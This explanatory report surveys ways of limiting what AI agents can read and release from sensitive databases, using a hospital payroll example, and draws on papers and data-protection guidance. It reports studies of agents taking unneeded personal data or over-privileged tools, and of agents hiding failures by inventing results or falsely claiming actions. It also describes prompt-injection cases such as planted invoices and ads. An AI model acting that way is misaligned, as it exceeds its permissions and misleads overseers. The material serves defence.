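The hospital could use both controls, with the formal auditor checking every total and the gatekeeper allowed only to add refusals. Even a mistaken or manipulated gatekeeper could then not release a total that the auditor had blocked. But the gatekeeper would be the only protection against an analyst working out a salary from a grade and a pay scale. When it wrongly refused a query, the analyst would still go without an answer unless a person reviewed the doubtful cases.

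## Rules on data flow inside the database

A database can enforce fixed rules on how it combines and releases records, based on the rows that went into each result. This avoids relying on a language model to judge queries, since the model can miss a leak or be misled by text. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) describes rules of this kind for databases that AI agents query. The rules apply to every query, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

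### Tracing a result back to its rows

Provenance is an account of which input rows produced each row of a result, and how. Database researchers write it as an algebraic expression, with multiplication for rows that a query joins and addition for rows that it adds up. Suppose the hospital has a department, d, with two employees, a and b. A query joins the department table to the payroll table and totals the department's pay. The provenance of that total is

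d·a + d·b

The database might find it faster to add up the salaries before looking up the department. The total would be the same, but the provenance would be

d·(a + b)

The first expression contains four row references and the second contains three. A rule requiring at least four would therefore accept or reject the query depending on how the database ran it, which nobody can predict when writing the rule. Summers and Wu avoid this by multiplying out every expression and applying rules only to the resulting list of products. That list, here d·a and d·b, is the same however the database runs the query.

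A rule can have five parts:

- `SOURCE` names the tables whose rows the rule protects.
- `SINK` limits the rule to queries that write to a particular table.
- `DIMENSION` brings in other information, such as the user's role.
- `CONSTRAINT` states the condition that the contributing rows must meet.
- `ON FAIL` removes the offending row, cancels the query or runs a function that the administrator has chosen.

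### The tax agent

Summers and Wu's main example is an agent that prepares a tax return. It reads a table of credit card receipts and copies the deductible ones into a table of expenses, with an estimate of how much of each was for business. Three rules apply:

- Every result must combine the receipts of at least two users, unless an administrator runs the query.
- Every expense must come from a real receipt with the same ID, so the agent can't invent one.
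- The agent may deduct no more than 50% of a meal, as US tax law requires.

With its columns renamed for clarity, the rule about meals looks like this:

```sql
SOURCE Receipts R
SINK Expenses E
CONSTRAINT R.category <> 'Meal' OR E.business_share <= 0.5
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

Suppose the agent tries to add an expense that deducts more than half the cost of the meal on receipt 3. The new row's provenance is that single receipt. The row passes the privacy rule only because the agent has inherited an administrator's role, and it passes the rule against invented expenses because the IDs match. It fails the rule about meals, so the database leaves it out. Ordinary permissions would have allowed it, since the agent can read receipts and write expenses.

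The exception for administrators is risky with agents. Ma and colleagues found that agents commonly have higher privileges than they need, and such an agent might be exempt from the privacy rule without anyone intending it.

### A payroll rule that runs with the query

Recording the full provenance of every result can make a query up to 10,000 times slower. Summers and Wu's system, Passant, instead rewrites each query so that the database calculates only the figures needed to apply the rule, in the same pass as the answer.

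Suppose the hospital requires every figure from the payroll table to draw on at least ten people:

```sql
SOURCE payroll
CONSTRAINT COUNT(DISTINCT payroll.staff_id) >= 10
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

An agent asks for the total pay in each specialty. Passant would turn its query into something like this:

```sql
SELECT specialty, total
FROM (SELECT specialty, SUM(salary) AS total,
             COUNT(DISTINCT staff_id) AS people
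      FROM payroll
      GROUP BY specialty) AS t
WHERE people >= 10;
```

While the database adds up the salaries in each specialty, it also collects staff IDs to count the people included. It then removes any specialty with fewer than ten people and leaves the count out of the result. The result would include the hospital's dozen cardiologists but not a specialty with four doctors. A request for the pay of cardiologists over 60 would return nothing. A request for a list of individual salaries would also return nothing, because each row would draw on one person.

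This method suits figures that the database can compute from partial results, such as counts, sums and maximums. For other figures, Passant has to join the original tables to the result, which is usually slower.

The payroll rule sets a minimum group size, but the same language can restrict which records a query combines. In one of Summers and Wu's examples, a doctor can read customer profiles and health records but cannot join them unless the customer has consented. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025), an earlier paper on the idea, gives the example of a US education law that requires schools to report test scores separately for each ethnic group. A rule can enforce this by cancelling any query whose averages mix the groups.

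### Where a rule on one query falls short

The payroll rule does not stop the subtraction, because both totals draw on far more than ten people. Summers and Wu enforce rules within a single query and leave sequences of queries to future work. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, describes this gap with nearly the same example. An agent totals a department's travel expenses with and without one employee, and the difference is that employee's expenses. The paper argues that a system should check the whole chain of steps, including those outside the database.

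The consent rule has the same weakness. An agent can fetch the customer profiles in one query and the health records in another, then itself match them by customer ID.

Even a single query can reveal a salary under the payroll rule, because the rule counts the people behind a figure but ignores how much each contributes. For example, a query can sum the salaries while counting everyone except the cardiologist as zero. The sum draws on all 100 rows, so it passes and returns the cardiologist's salary of 88k. AWS blocks this kind of query by default.

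An older system, DataLawyer, supports rules that refer to the provenance of other queries. According to Summers and Wu, it more than doubles the running time of every query.

### Speed and a comparison with language models

Summers and Wu tested Passant on TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, using five database engines: DuckDB, Umbra, PostgreSQL, DataFusion and SQL Server. The average overhead was close to zero on all five. In a more detailed test on DuckDB, it stayed below 10% for every query except one, which contained a condition that Passant had to rewrite as a join. Methods that recorded provenance before checking it had much higher overhead, and one slowed some queries by 2,000% to 75,000%.

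Passant can also handle very large numbers of similar rules. If every employee chooses a minimum group size for the payroll table, Passant enforces only the largest, so a million such rules take no longer to check than one. However, an employee who chose 101 would block every total, because the table has only 100 people. Applying each person's minimum only to totals that include their own salary would be fairer, but Summers and Wu warn that rules of this kind can easily become too hard to enforce efficiently.

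They also compared Passant with language models on 13 queries and up to 32 simple rules, such as a limit on the average quantity in an order. Each model received the query and the first 100 rows of its result. Passant was always correct and took a tiny fraction of the time the models took. Ang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 took 0.8 to 2.2 seconds in a test of this kind and scored an F1 of only 0.4.

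This is weak evidence that language models can't apply such rules. The rules concerned the rows behind each result, which the models weren't given, so they often had to guess. A newer model would also be unable to judge an average reliably without the data behind it. In another of Summers and Wu's tests, GPT-5.2 was given a description of the allowed status changes in its prompt and judged 1,000 updates, 30% of them invalid, without a mistake. Passant also made no mistakes and was about 100 times faster.

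Passant covers most ordinary SQL, including joins, unions, totals and `EXISTS` conditions. It excludes recursive queries, operations that find rows in one table with no match in another, and window functions, which calculate running totals and rankings. Researchers have not agreed on how to define provenance for these operations. Passant can handle the `NOT` in the payroll subtraction because it only filters rows one at a time. The hospital would have to refuse the excluded queries, because otherwise an agent could avoid a rule by rephrasing its question.

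### Blockaid and the limits of what a user may learn

*Blockaid* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that takes earlier answers into account. The system sits between a web application and its database. An administrator writes views that together define everything a user may learn. Unlike LinkedIn's masking views, these never replace the tables in a query. Blockaid either passes the query on unchanged or blocks it.

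In one Blockaid example, calendar users may see their own attendance records and the details of events they attend. If the application requests the title of event 5, Blockaid blocks the query because the user might not be attending. If the application first checks the attendance records and finds that the user is attending, Blockaid allows the query for the title.

The test considers every pair of possible databases, D₁ and D₂, that agree on all the views and on all the earlier answers. Blockaid allows a query Q only if

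Q(D₁) = Q(D₂)

for every such pair. In other words, the views and earlier answers must already determine the result. Like a simulatable auditor, Blockaid decides without looking at the new answer.

Earlier answers can only reduce the number of queries Blockaid refuses, because each one leaves fewer possible databases to consider, whereas in query auditing they lead to more refusals. Blockaid can safely discard earlier answers at the end of each web request, as Zhang and colleagues' version does, because every answer it allows follows from the views, and so does any combination of those answers.

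This principle would stop the payroll subtraction. Suppose the hospital's views contain only the headcount and total pay for women and for men. An agent may ask for the total pay of all staff, because it can be calculated from those views. The system would refuse to give the total without the cardiologist, in every session and for every sub-agent, because the views don't contain enough information to calculate it. Analysts with the same views would learn nothing more by pooling their answers.

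The actual system can't enforce this policy. It treats a sum as revealing every value included in it, so it would refuse a query for the women's total unless the analyst could read each woman's salary. It also doesn't support `GROUP BY`. These limits caused no false refusals in the web applications that Zhang and colleagues tested, but they rule out most of a pay analyst's work.

A version that handled sums properly would still require the hospital to decide in advance which totals people may learn. The hospital could use Chin and Ozsoyoglu's row test to check that those totals don't isolate anybody. The hospital would also have to control updates, because they can expose a new employee's pay, as they can in query auditing.

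Blockaid checks queries with automated theorem provers, which often take hundreds of milliseconds. To save time, it stores each decision in a general form that covers similar queries by other users. With these stored decisions, Blockaid increased median page load time by up to 12% on three web applications. Without them, some pages took more than 200 times as long. An agent would probably benefit less from stored decisions than a web application, which sends the same few kinds of query repeatedly.

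### Labels that follow data between steps

Passant checks a result as the database produces it, but an agent may then copy that result into a file, its memory or an email. Information-flow control attaches a label to each value and copies the label to anything derived from that value. When an agent combines two values, the new value carries the restrictions of both. The system checks the labels before the agent sends data out through a tool.

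*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two such systems for agents. Fides labels data by how confidential it is and how far its source can be trusted. CaMeL separates the agent's plan from the data the agent reads, so text in an invoice can supply an amount to pay but can't add a step to the plan. Both are designed mainly to stop untrusted data from influencing important actions.

Labels can stop one version of the payroll leak. If a supplier's invoice contains instructions for the agent to run both sums and email the results, a label that keeps payroll data inside the hospital blocks the email, even if the agent doesn't recognise the attack.

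*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FlowSeal, which tracks the sensitive records an agent has read. When the agent sends or shares something, FlowSeal allows trusted destinations and blocks untrusted ones. In less clear cases, a separate language model compares the records with the outgoing message. To catch the payroll subtraction, that model would have to identify 88k as the difference between two totals.

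*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends Data Flow Control to agents' tool calls. The system stores every tool's inputs and outputs in tables and checks each new call before it runs. In one example, a user asks an agent to buy the same shirt again, and an advertisement contains an instruction to buy diet pills too. A rule that product IDs must come from the user's order history blocks the diet pill purchase.

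When a call breaks a rule, the system explains why and asks the agent to rewrite the call as SQL that takes its values from the stored tables. On the AgentDyn benchmark, one model completed 61% of its tasks with this system, and no attacks succeeded. Ending the run at the first violation was just as safe but reduced task completion by 36.2%. The benchmark mostly tests single tool calls, and Summers, Raghunath and colleagues leave more general rules about sequences of calls to future work.

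### Does information-flow control cover both kinds of leak?

Lahjouji and Colaco map nine groups of controls against six kinds of leak. They conclude that only information-flow control covers both compositional leakage and inference across a session, and they recommend it to anyone who can adopt just one advanced control. But in their map, differential privacy also covers both at least partly, so they appear to mean that information-flow control is the only main remedy for both.

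Their argument is that information-flow control follows the path data takes instead of checking only where it ends up. That is a good reason to expect it to catch data passing through logs, memory and other agents. It doesn't show that labels can detect what a combination of figures reveals. For the payroll table, that depends on what the labels record:

| Rule attached to each payroll total | Pay-gap report | Agent reports the difference, 88k | Agent reports the two totals separately |
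|---|---|---|---|
| Pay analysts may see it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay analysts may not see it | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| An answer may use only one total | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| An answer must draw on at least ten people | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| An answer must not isolate one person | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |

The ten-person rule fails because a result's label usually includes every name from the labels of its inputs. The label on the total for all staff lists 100 people, and the label on the other total lists 99 of them. The label on their difference would list all 100, although the difference reveals only one person's pay. The last rule needs labels that record how much each person's pay counts towards a figure. With those labels, 99 people cancel out when the agent subtracts the totals, and only the cardiologist is left. These labels are the rows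 of Chin and Ozsoyoglu's matrix, so the system would be doing the sum auditor's calculation.

### Deductions inside the model

Even detailed labels work only if the system can track the subtraction. If the language model subtracts internally, the system can track only the two totals given to the model and the sentence the model produces. The system can give that sentence the labels of all the data the model has read, but then harmless sentences get those labels too. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls this problem over-tainting.

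Some systems reduce it by giving the model named placeholders instead of the data. The model might write `total_a - total_b` and leave the arithmetic to a program, which can calculate the right label. According to the same survey, this kind of tracking can add substantial running time. Placeholders also limit exploration, since an agent that can't see the figures can't notice which department stands out.

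*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that tries to detect a model's hidden use of data by examining the log after an agent's run. If the source data doesn't visibly reappear in an action, NeuroTaint tests whether the agent would have acted the same way without that data. A similar test could show that an answer of 88k depended on both payroll totals, but only after the agent had given that answer.

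In 400 test scenarios, NeuroTaint achieved an F1 score of 0.928 at finding such flows, compared with 0.522 for Fides. Cai and colleagues built the test around the kinds of flow their system was designed to find, so the gap may be smaller on other tests. One of their examples is still evidence against Lahjouji and Colaco's conclusion. An agent stores a confidential revenue forecast in its memory, and three days later it puts the figures in a report. Fides misses this because its labels disappear when the first session ends. Information-flow control can therefore cover several sessions only if the system saves the labels along with the data.

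### Deductions by the user

Labels cannot track a figure once a person has read it, so an analyst who gets the two payroll totals on different days can still subtract one from the other outside the database. To prevent this, the system has to refuse the second total, which requires a query history and a test such as the sum auditor's.

Labels can make that history more complete. Suppose the agent's shared memory holds the 6,220k total with a label showing which query produced it. When the agent passes the total to a second analyst, the system can add that query to the second analyst's history, even though this analyst never ran it. The sum auditor would then refuse the 6,132k total to both analysts.

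## Where an agent's purpose comes from

The purpose of a query matters for problems such as an agent reading a whole staff file to answer a question about one column, although an auditor can refuse the second payroll total without knowing why anyone wants it. Byun and Li considered taking purposes from users' statements, registered applications or context. Agents offer another source, the user's request, which normally comes before the agent touches any data. Two recent designs turn that request into temporary permissions.

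### A certificate for each request

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) considers an agent whose credentials let it read and export records. If a user asks it to show this period's records and summarise anything odd, the permission check would still allow a bulk export, although nothing in the request calls for one.

Their design puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. It works as follows:

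1. The gateway takes the user's own message. It leaves out attachments, web pages, tool results, the agent's earlier replies and its long-term memory, because an attacker may have influenced any of them.
2. A classifier turns the message into a short-lived record called an intent certificate. The classifier can be a set of fixed rules, a language model or a mixture.
3. The gateway hides every tool that the certificate does not cover.
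4. When the agent calls a tool it can still see, the gateway compares the call with the certificate. It then runs the call, refuses it, asks the user to clarify, or holds it for review.

If a pay analyst asked the hospital's agent to compare what women and men earned this year, a simplified certificate might look like this:

```json
{
  "allowed": ["read", "summarize"],
  "denied": ["create", "update", "delete", "export", "admin"],
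  "resources": { "table": "payroll", "year": 2026 },
  "maxRisk": "low",
  "confidence": 0.86,
  "expiresAfter": "5 minutes"
}
```

The confidence score affects only how cautious the gateway is. If the score is low, the gateway asks the user a question. If it is medium, the gateway produces a draft that somebody must review. The gateway runs a call immediately only if the score is high and the risk is low.

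A certificate can never add permissions:

calls allowed = calls the account permits ∩ calls the certificate permits

If the classifier misclassifies the request, or an attacker corrupts it, the agent still can't do anything its account forbids. Keeping the agent within the request is harder, because the certificate must be no broader than the request and the gateway must not underestimate what a call will do.

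Some requests need more than one certificate. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user picks, the first certificate covers only finding and displaying the duplicates. The gateway issues a second one for the deletion after the user chooses a record.

The certificate above would not stop the payroll subtraction, because both totals are read from this year's payroll table. A narrower certificate might allow only totals grouped by sex, which would block the total for the women and the cardiologist. But if a manager asked how much the senior cardiologist raises the men's average pay, the request itself would require both figures.

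### Safe runs with little finished work

Zhu and Wang ran the full system with three open models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B. Each model attempted 34 invented tasks three times, which gave 306 trials. In 198 trials, the task was ambiguous, contained an attack, or contained a mismatch between the request and the proposed action. No unsafe action was completed in these 198 trials, but the gateway accepted 40 unsafe drafts for review.

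The other 108 trials were ordinary requests, and the system completed none of them outright. It turned 36 into drafts. In 67 the model wrote an invalid call, in four the system asked for clarification, and in one the model requested an unknown kind of action. Most of the requests therefore failed because models used the tools incorrectly, not because of the certificates. The invalid calls also weaken the safety result, since agents that often fail to write a valid call have fewer chances to do harm. Zhu and Wang did not run the same models without certificates, so the trials can't show how much protection the certificates added.

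The 40 unsafe drafts show where the method is weakest. In 24, the agent tried to create a record with a larger amount than the user requested, and the certificate's limit was missing or too loose. In the other 16, misleading tool descriptions steered the agent towards a draft the certificate seemed to allow.

A separate test of 55 requests per model points to the cause. The models correctly identified the kind of action 73% to 85% of the time, but the exact records or limits only 18% to 58% of the time. A language model can usually tell that a pay analyst wants to read payroll data, but it is much less reliable at working out which payroll data.

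Stricter checks on the limits would have rejected all 40 unsafe drafts but would also have cut the useful drafts from 36 to 15. Zhu and Wang calculated this from the old logs, using rules written after they had seen the failures, so the checks may do worse on new cases.

In 54 attack tasks, Llama-3.3-70B proposed something unsafe 89% of the time when it could see every tool. Hiding the tools that did not fit the request reduced this to 59%, and checking each proposed call stopped the remaining unsafe calls.

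### A policy written for one task

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, an earlier design from Google in which a language model separate from the agent writes a security policy for each task. The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation, some sample policies and any other information the developer has decided to trust. In the prototype, an assistant for files and email, the trusted information included the date, the user's name, email addresses and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of files or emails.

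One sample task is to find unread work emails and reply to any that are urgent. The policy for two of the tool's commands is:

| Command | Allowed | Condition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Yes | From Alice, to a work address, with "urgent" in the subject | The task requires urgent replies |
| Delete an email | No | None | The task does not involve deleting anything |

Ordinary code checks each command against these conditions, so text in an email can't make it grant an exception. If the code refuses a command, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something else. A user or an expert can also use the written reasons to review the policy.

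The sample policy would block a reply with the subject "Server down", even if it were urgent, and would allow a harmful message to a colleague if the subject contained the right word.

Tsai and Bagdasarian gave the agent 20 tasks, such as backing up important files by email, and ran each five times with Gemini 1.5 Pro under four arrangements:

| Policy | Average tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No restrictions | 14.0 |
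| Everything except deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| No changes to files or email | 0 |

Conseca cost two tasks out of 20. The last row is a weak comparison, because every task required the agent to change something.

The security test used one planted email, which told the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems. The unrestricted agent did so even when the user had asked it only to sort emails. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This is encouraging, but a test with one planted instruction is weak evidence of how well Conseca would stop attackers who adapt to the policy.

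The policy writer's limited view makes it safer but less accurate. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a manager's email requests, the policy writer can't read the email, so it can't know which actions to allow. If the developer let it read the email, an attacker could also send it text that way. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Conseca's guarantees depend on the policy writer being safe, which the design assumes.

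Conseca checks each action separately, so it would allow the payroll subtraction whenever its policy allowed both sums. Tsai and Bagdasarian recognise that individually harmless actions can be harmful in combination, but leave rules about sequences of actions to future work. Neither their tests nor Zhu and Wang's involved an agent writing SQL.

### Four sources compared

An organisation could take an agent's purpose from the agent's own statement, from its account, from a policy based on the user's request, or from a person who approves each access. These sources fail in different ways:

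| Source of purpose | The agent makes a mistake | Prompt injection diverts the agent | The user lies about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's statement | The statement may repeat the mistake | The attacker can choose the purpose | The agent repeats the lie |
| Agent's account | Anything the account permits can happen | Anything the account permits can happen | The lie gains nothing, but the user can misuse the whole account |
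| Policy from the request | Blocked if outside the request | Blocked if outside the request | The policy allows what the lie calls for |
| Human approval | Blocked if the approver notices | Blocked if the approver notices | Blocked only if someone else approves and checks |

An agent's statement of its purpose is useful as guidance for an honest agent but not as a control. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent given a specific purpose refused to treat customers with blank or unconfirmed consent as eligible for marketing. Across 30 runs, the logs contained 108 passages where it rejected doubtful records. The paper treats these passages as evidence of what the agent did, not why, because a model's explanation of an action may not reflect what caused it.

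An account's purpose can be combined with facts about the user. *Beyond Zero* (2026) gives the untested example of a sales agent that tries to open a sensitive planning document. The agent and its user both pass the identity checks. But the user works only on financial services customers in one region, and normally only the strategy and finance teams read the document, so the system requires further proof. A user can't get past this check by inventing a task, because the work assignment comes from the organisation's records.

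A policy derived from the request protects best against prompt injection, provided the system sets the policy before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. This approach resembles the plan-based test that Tschantz and colleagues proposed for auditors, but the system applies it in advance and more crudely. It does not protect against a dishonest user. If a manager who is merely curious asks the agent to estimate the savings from the senior cardiologist's retirement, the policy will allow the totals that reveal the cardiologist's salary.

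Human approval works only while people pay attention. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns of approval fatigue and of users who grant more access than necessary. An agent working in the user's browser may also give the approval itself. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) found that misleading text on a web page led agents to authorise access in all 73 undefended attack runs. A service that checked requests against the user's original task rejected all 70 it received.

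Approving one policy per task would be less tiring than approving 40 queries, and Conseca lets developers ask users to approve policies. But this doesn't stop users from lying about their purpose, since they approve their own agent's policy. For sensitive data such as salaries, the hospital would need a second person to approve the policy.

### Do agents take more than they need?

In several 2026 experiments, agents often took more data or used more powerful tools than a task required, even when nobody was attacking them.

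Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, tested ten models on 1,182 invented office tasks. Every task had a narrow way to finish it. In one, the agent needed two laboratory results and could request either those two fields or the patient's whole record, which included a national identity number and home address. The share of tasks in which a model took unnecessary personal data ranged from 6.8% for a small Llama model to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Five models also did the tasks with an added privacy instruction:

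| Model | Tasks completed | Took excess data | Took excess data with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.3% | 10.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 36.5% |

Models that completed more tasks tended to take more excess data, but GPT-5.1 completed the most in this table and took less than half as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The privacy instruction cut the excess by less than half for every model. Narrower tools would be more reliable, because an agent can't read a column that its tool doesn't return.

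Zhang and colleagues counted an item as necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. Data that only helped to check an answer therefore counted as excess, though a hospital might want its agent to make some of those checks.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied how agents choose tools. Each of their 544 scenarios offered six tools, any of which could do the job. Three were ordinary and three were more powerful. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error.

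Six of the 11 models chose a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios, and three did so in under 10%. In database tasks, the rate ranged from 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 67.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Errors made this more likely. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only five scenarios, but chose one in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. This matters for data agents because their queries often fail.

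General safety training did not reliably reduce models' use of unnecessarily powerful tools. One method cut a small Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's use of such tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at reducing that use worked better, lowering the rate for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0%.

It also helps somewhat to tell agents how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added labels such as "administer, cost 9/10" to the same scenarios. These labels reduced early use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels about response times did not. On most models, however, the agent mainly delayed using a powerful tool until every ordinary one had failed once, even though retrying an ordinary tool would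 have worked. Yang and colleagues' measure does not count these late switches, so it understates the problem.

Both groups used simulated tools. Parkinson and colleagues ran their tests in October 2026 on older models such as GPT-5.2, so the newest models may behave differently.

### Do agents give false reasons?

There is much less evidence about agents giving false reasons for access. Apparently, no one has published an experiment in which agents must justify a request for data and researchers check whether the justification is true.

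The closest studies concern agents' false reports about their work. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models tasks that something prevented them from doing properly. The agents typically hid the failure by guessing results, substituting another source for one they could not reach, or inventing files. Instructions not to do so had only a limited effect. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that claimed to have sent a message or removed sensitive details when the log showed no such action.

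These results make it risky to trust an agent's stated purpose, but they don't show how often agents would misstate one. An agent that hides a failure may be trying to look successful, and an agent requesting access may not face the same pressure. A hospital could test this by offering an agent data that is useful only for a forbidden purpose and comparing its stated reason with what it does next.

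### Purpose in data protection law

Purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), binds the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A user's request to an agent is therefore not automatically a lawful purpose. A hospital, for example, has to decide what its payroll data is for. Even a policy that matches a request perfectly may permit an unlawful use.

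Article 6(4) sets out how to judge whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one when the new use rests neither on the person's consent nor on a law that permits it. The organisation must consider, among other things:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned
- the nature of the data, especially whether it belongs to a specially protected category
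- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards such as encryption or replacing names with codes

Suppose the hospital collected salary data to pay its staff and now wants an agent to pick out employees to press into early retirement. The link between the two purposes is weak, employees can't easily refuse to give their employer the data, and the consequences could be serious. The use would be even harder to justify if the agent also used union membership, which the law specially protects. Weighing these factors means assessing the whole use of the data, and neither a certificate nor a Conseca policy provides that assessment. Zhu and Wang note that a certificate doesn't prove that later uses of the data will suit a privacy purpose.

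Article 5(1)(b) is more lenient towards statistical purposes, and does not regard further use for them as incompatible if the organisation applies suitable safeguards. According to the regulation's preamble, the result should be aggregate data that nobody uses to support decisions about a particular person. The pay-gap report fits this description, but the cardiologist's salary of 88k does not, even though an agent can calculate it from two statistics.

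Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has published the more detailed advice on agents, the 71-page *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). It covers the issues that agents add to an organisation's use of personal data, but does not rule on any particular system. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports that the AEPD calls for clear rules on what an agent may keep in memory, why and for how long. Storing data "just in case" can conflict with purpose limitation. An agent that serves several activities can also reuse data for a different purpose, for example if the hospital's pay agent stores salaries and later uses them in a recruitment task.

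*Purpose IR* (2026) offers a technical response to the memory problem by separating what an agent may read to finish a task from what it may keep afterwards. For example, an agent might read individual salaries to calculate an average but store only the average.

In October 2026 the AEPD also published ten recommendations for individuals. *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the AEPD advises users to give agents as little access as possible, require confirmation before an agent sends, shares or deletes anything, and avoid the "always allow" option. The AEPD also warns against tasks that combine private data, untrusted text and the ability to act. It adds that a user's permission does not cover other people's data, which is nearly all that a payroll agent handles.

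Britain has its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has said less so far. In a January announcement, the ICO (2026) promised to monitor agents throughout the year and to work with developers so that they know what the law requires. Its accompanying report offers "early thoughts" and four scenarios for the next two to five years. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the report is explicitly not guidance.

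### Can anyone list a general agent's purposes?

A company can register payroll as the purpose of a payroll program, but it can't list every purpose of a general-purpose agent when installing it, because people will use the agent for whatever tasks arise. A catch-all purpose such as "assisting staff" would permit almost anything.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) rejects this worry, which it attributes to the ICO. It argues that an agent's purpose can't be wider than its instructions and the tools its developer has connected, so excessive access is the developer's fault. The paper is right about who is responsible, but tools only determine what an agent can do, not why it does it. An agent can use the same SQL tool to prepare a pay-gap report or to satisfy a manager's curiosity.

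Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that nobody can foresee every task, so Conseca writes its policy when the request arrives. This works when the request describes the task, but it works badly for "deal with my manager's email" and for open-ended analysis such as "find out why pay costs rose", where the agent learns what it needs only by looking. Zhu and Wang address this by issuing new certificates as the task becomes clearer. But each certificate that needs the user's confirmation interrupts the work, and many interruptions would bring back approval fatigue.

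The hospital could instead list purposes for its data. An agent may have thousands of uses, but the payroll table has only a few, such as paying staff, planning budgets and studying pay gaps. The gateway would match each request that uses the table to one of these purposes, and refer it to a person when none fits. A request to rewrite a memo would need no purpose, because it wouldn't involve payroll data.

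This would require a shared way of expressing purposes. Surapani and colleagues found that existing systems can pass structured facts along with a request, but that no vocabulary for purposes that a person has approved is widely adopted. Until one is, the payroll database may be unable to reliably interpret a purpose that another company's agent sends it.
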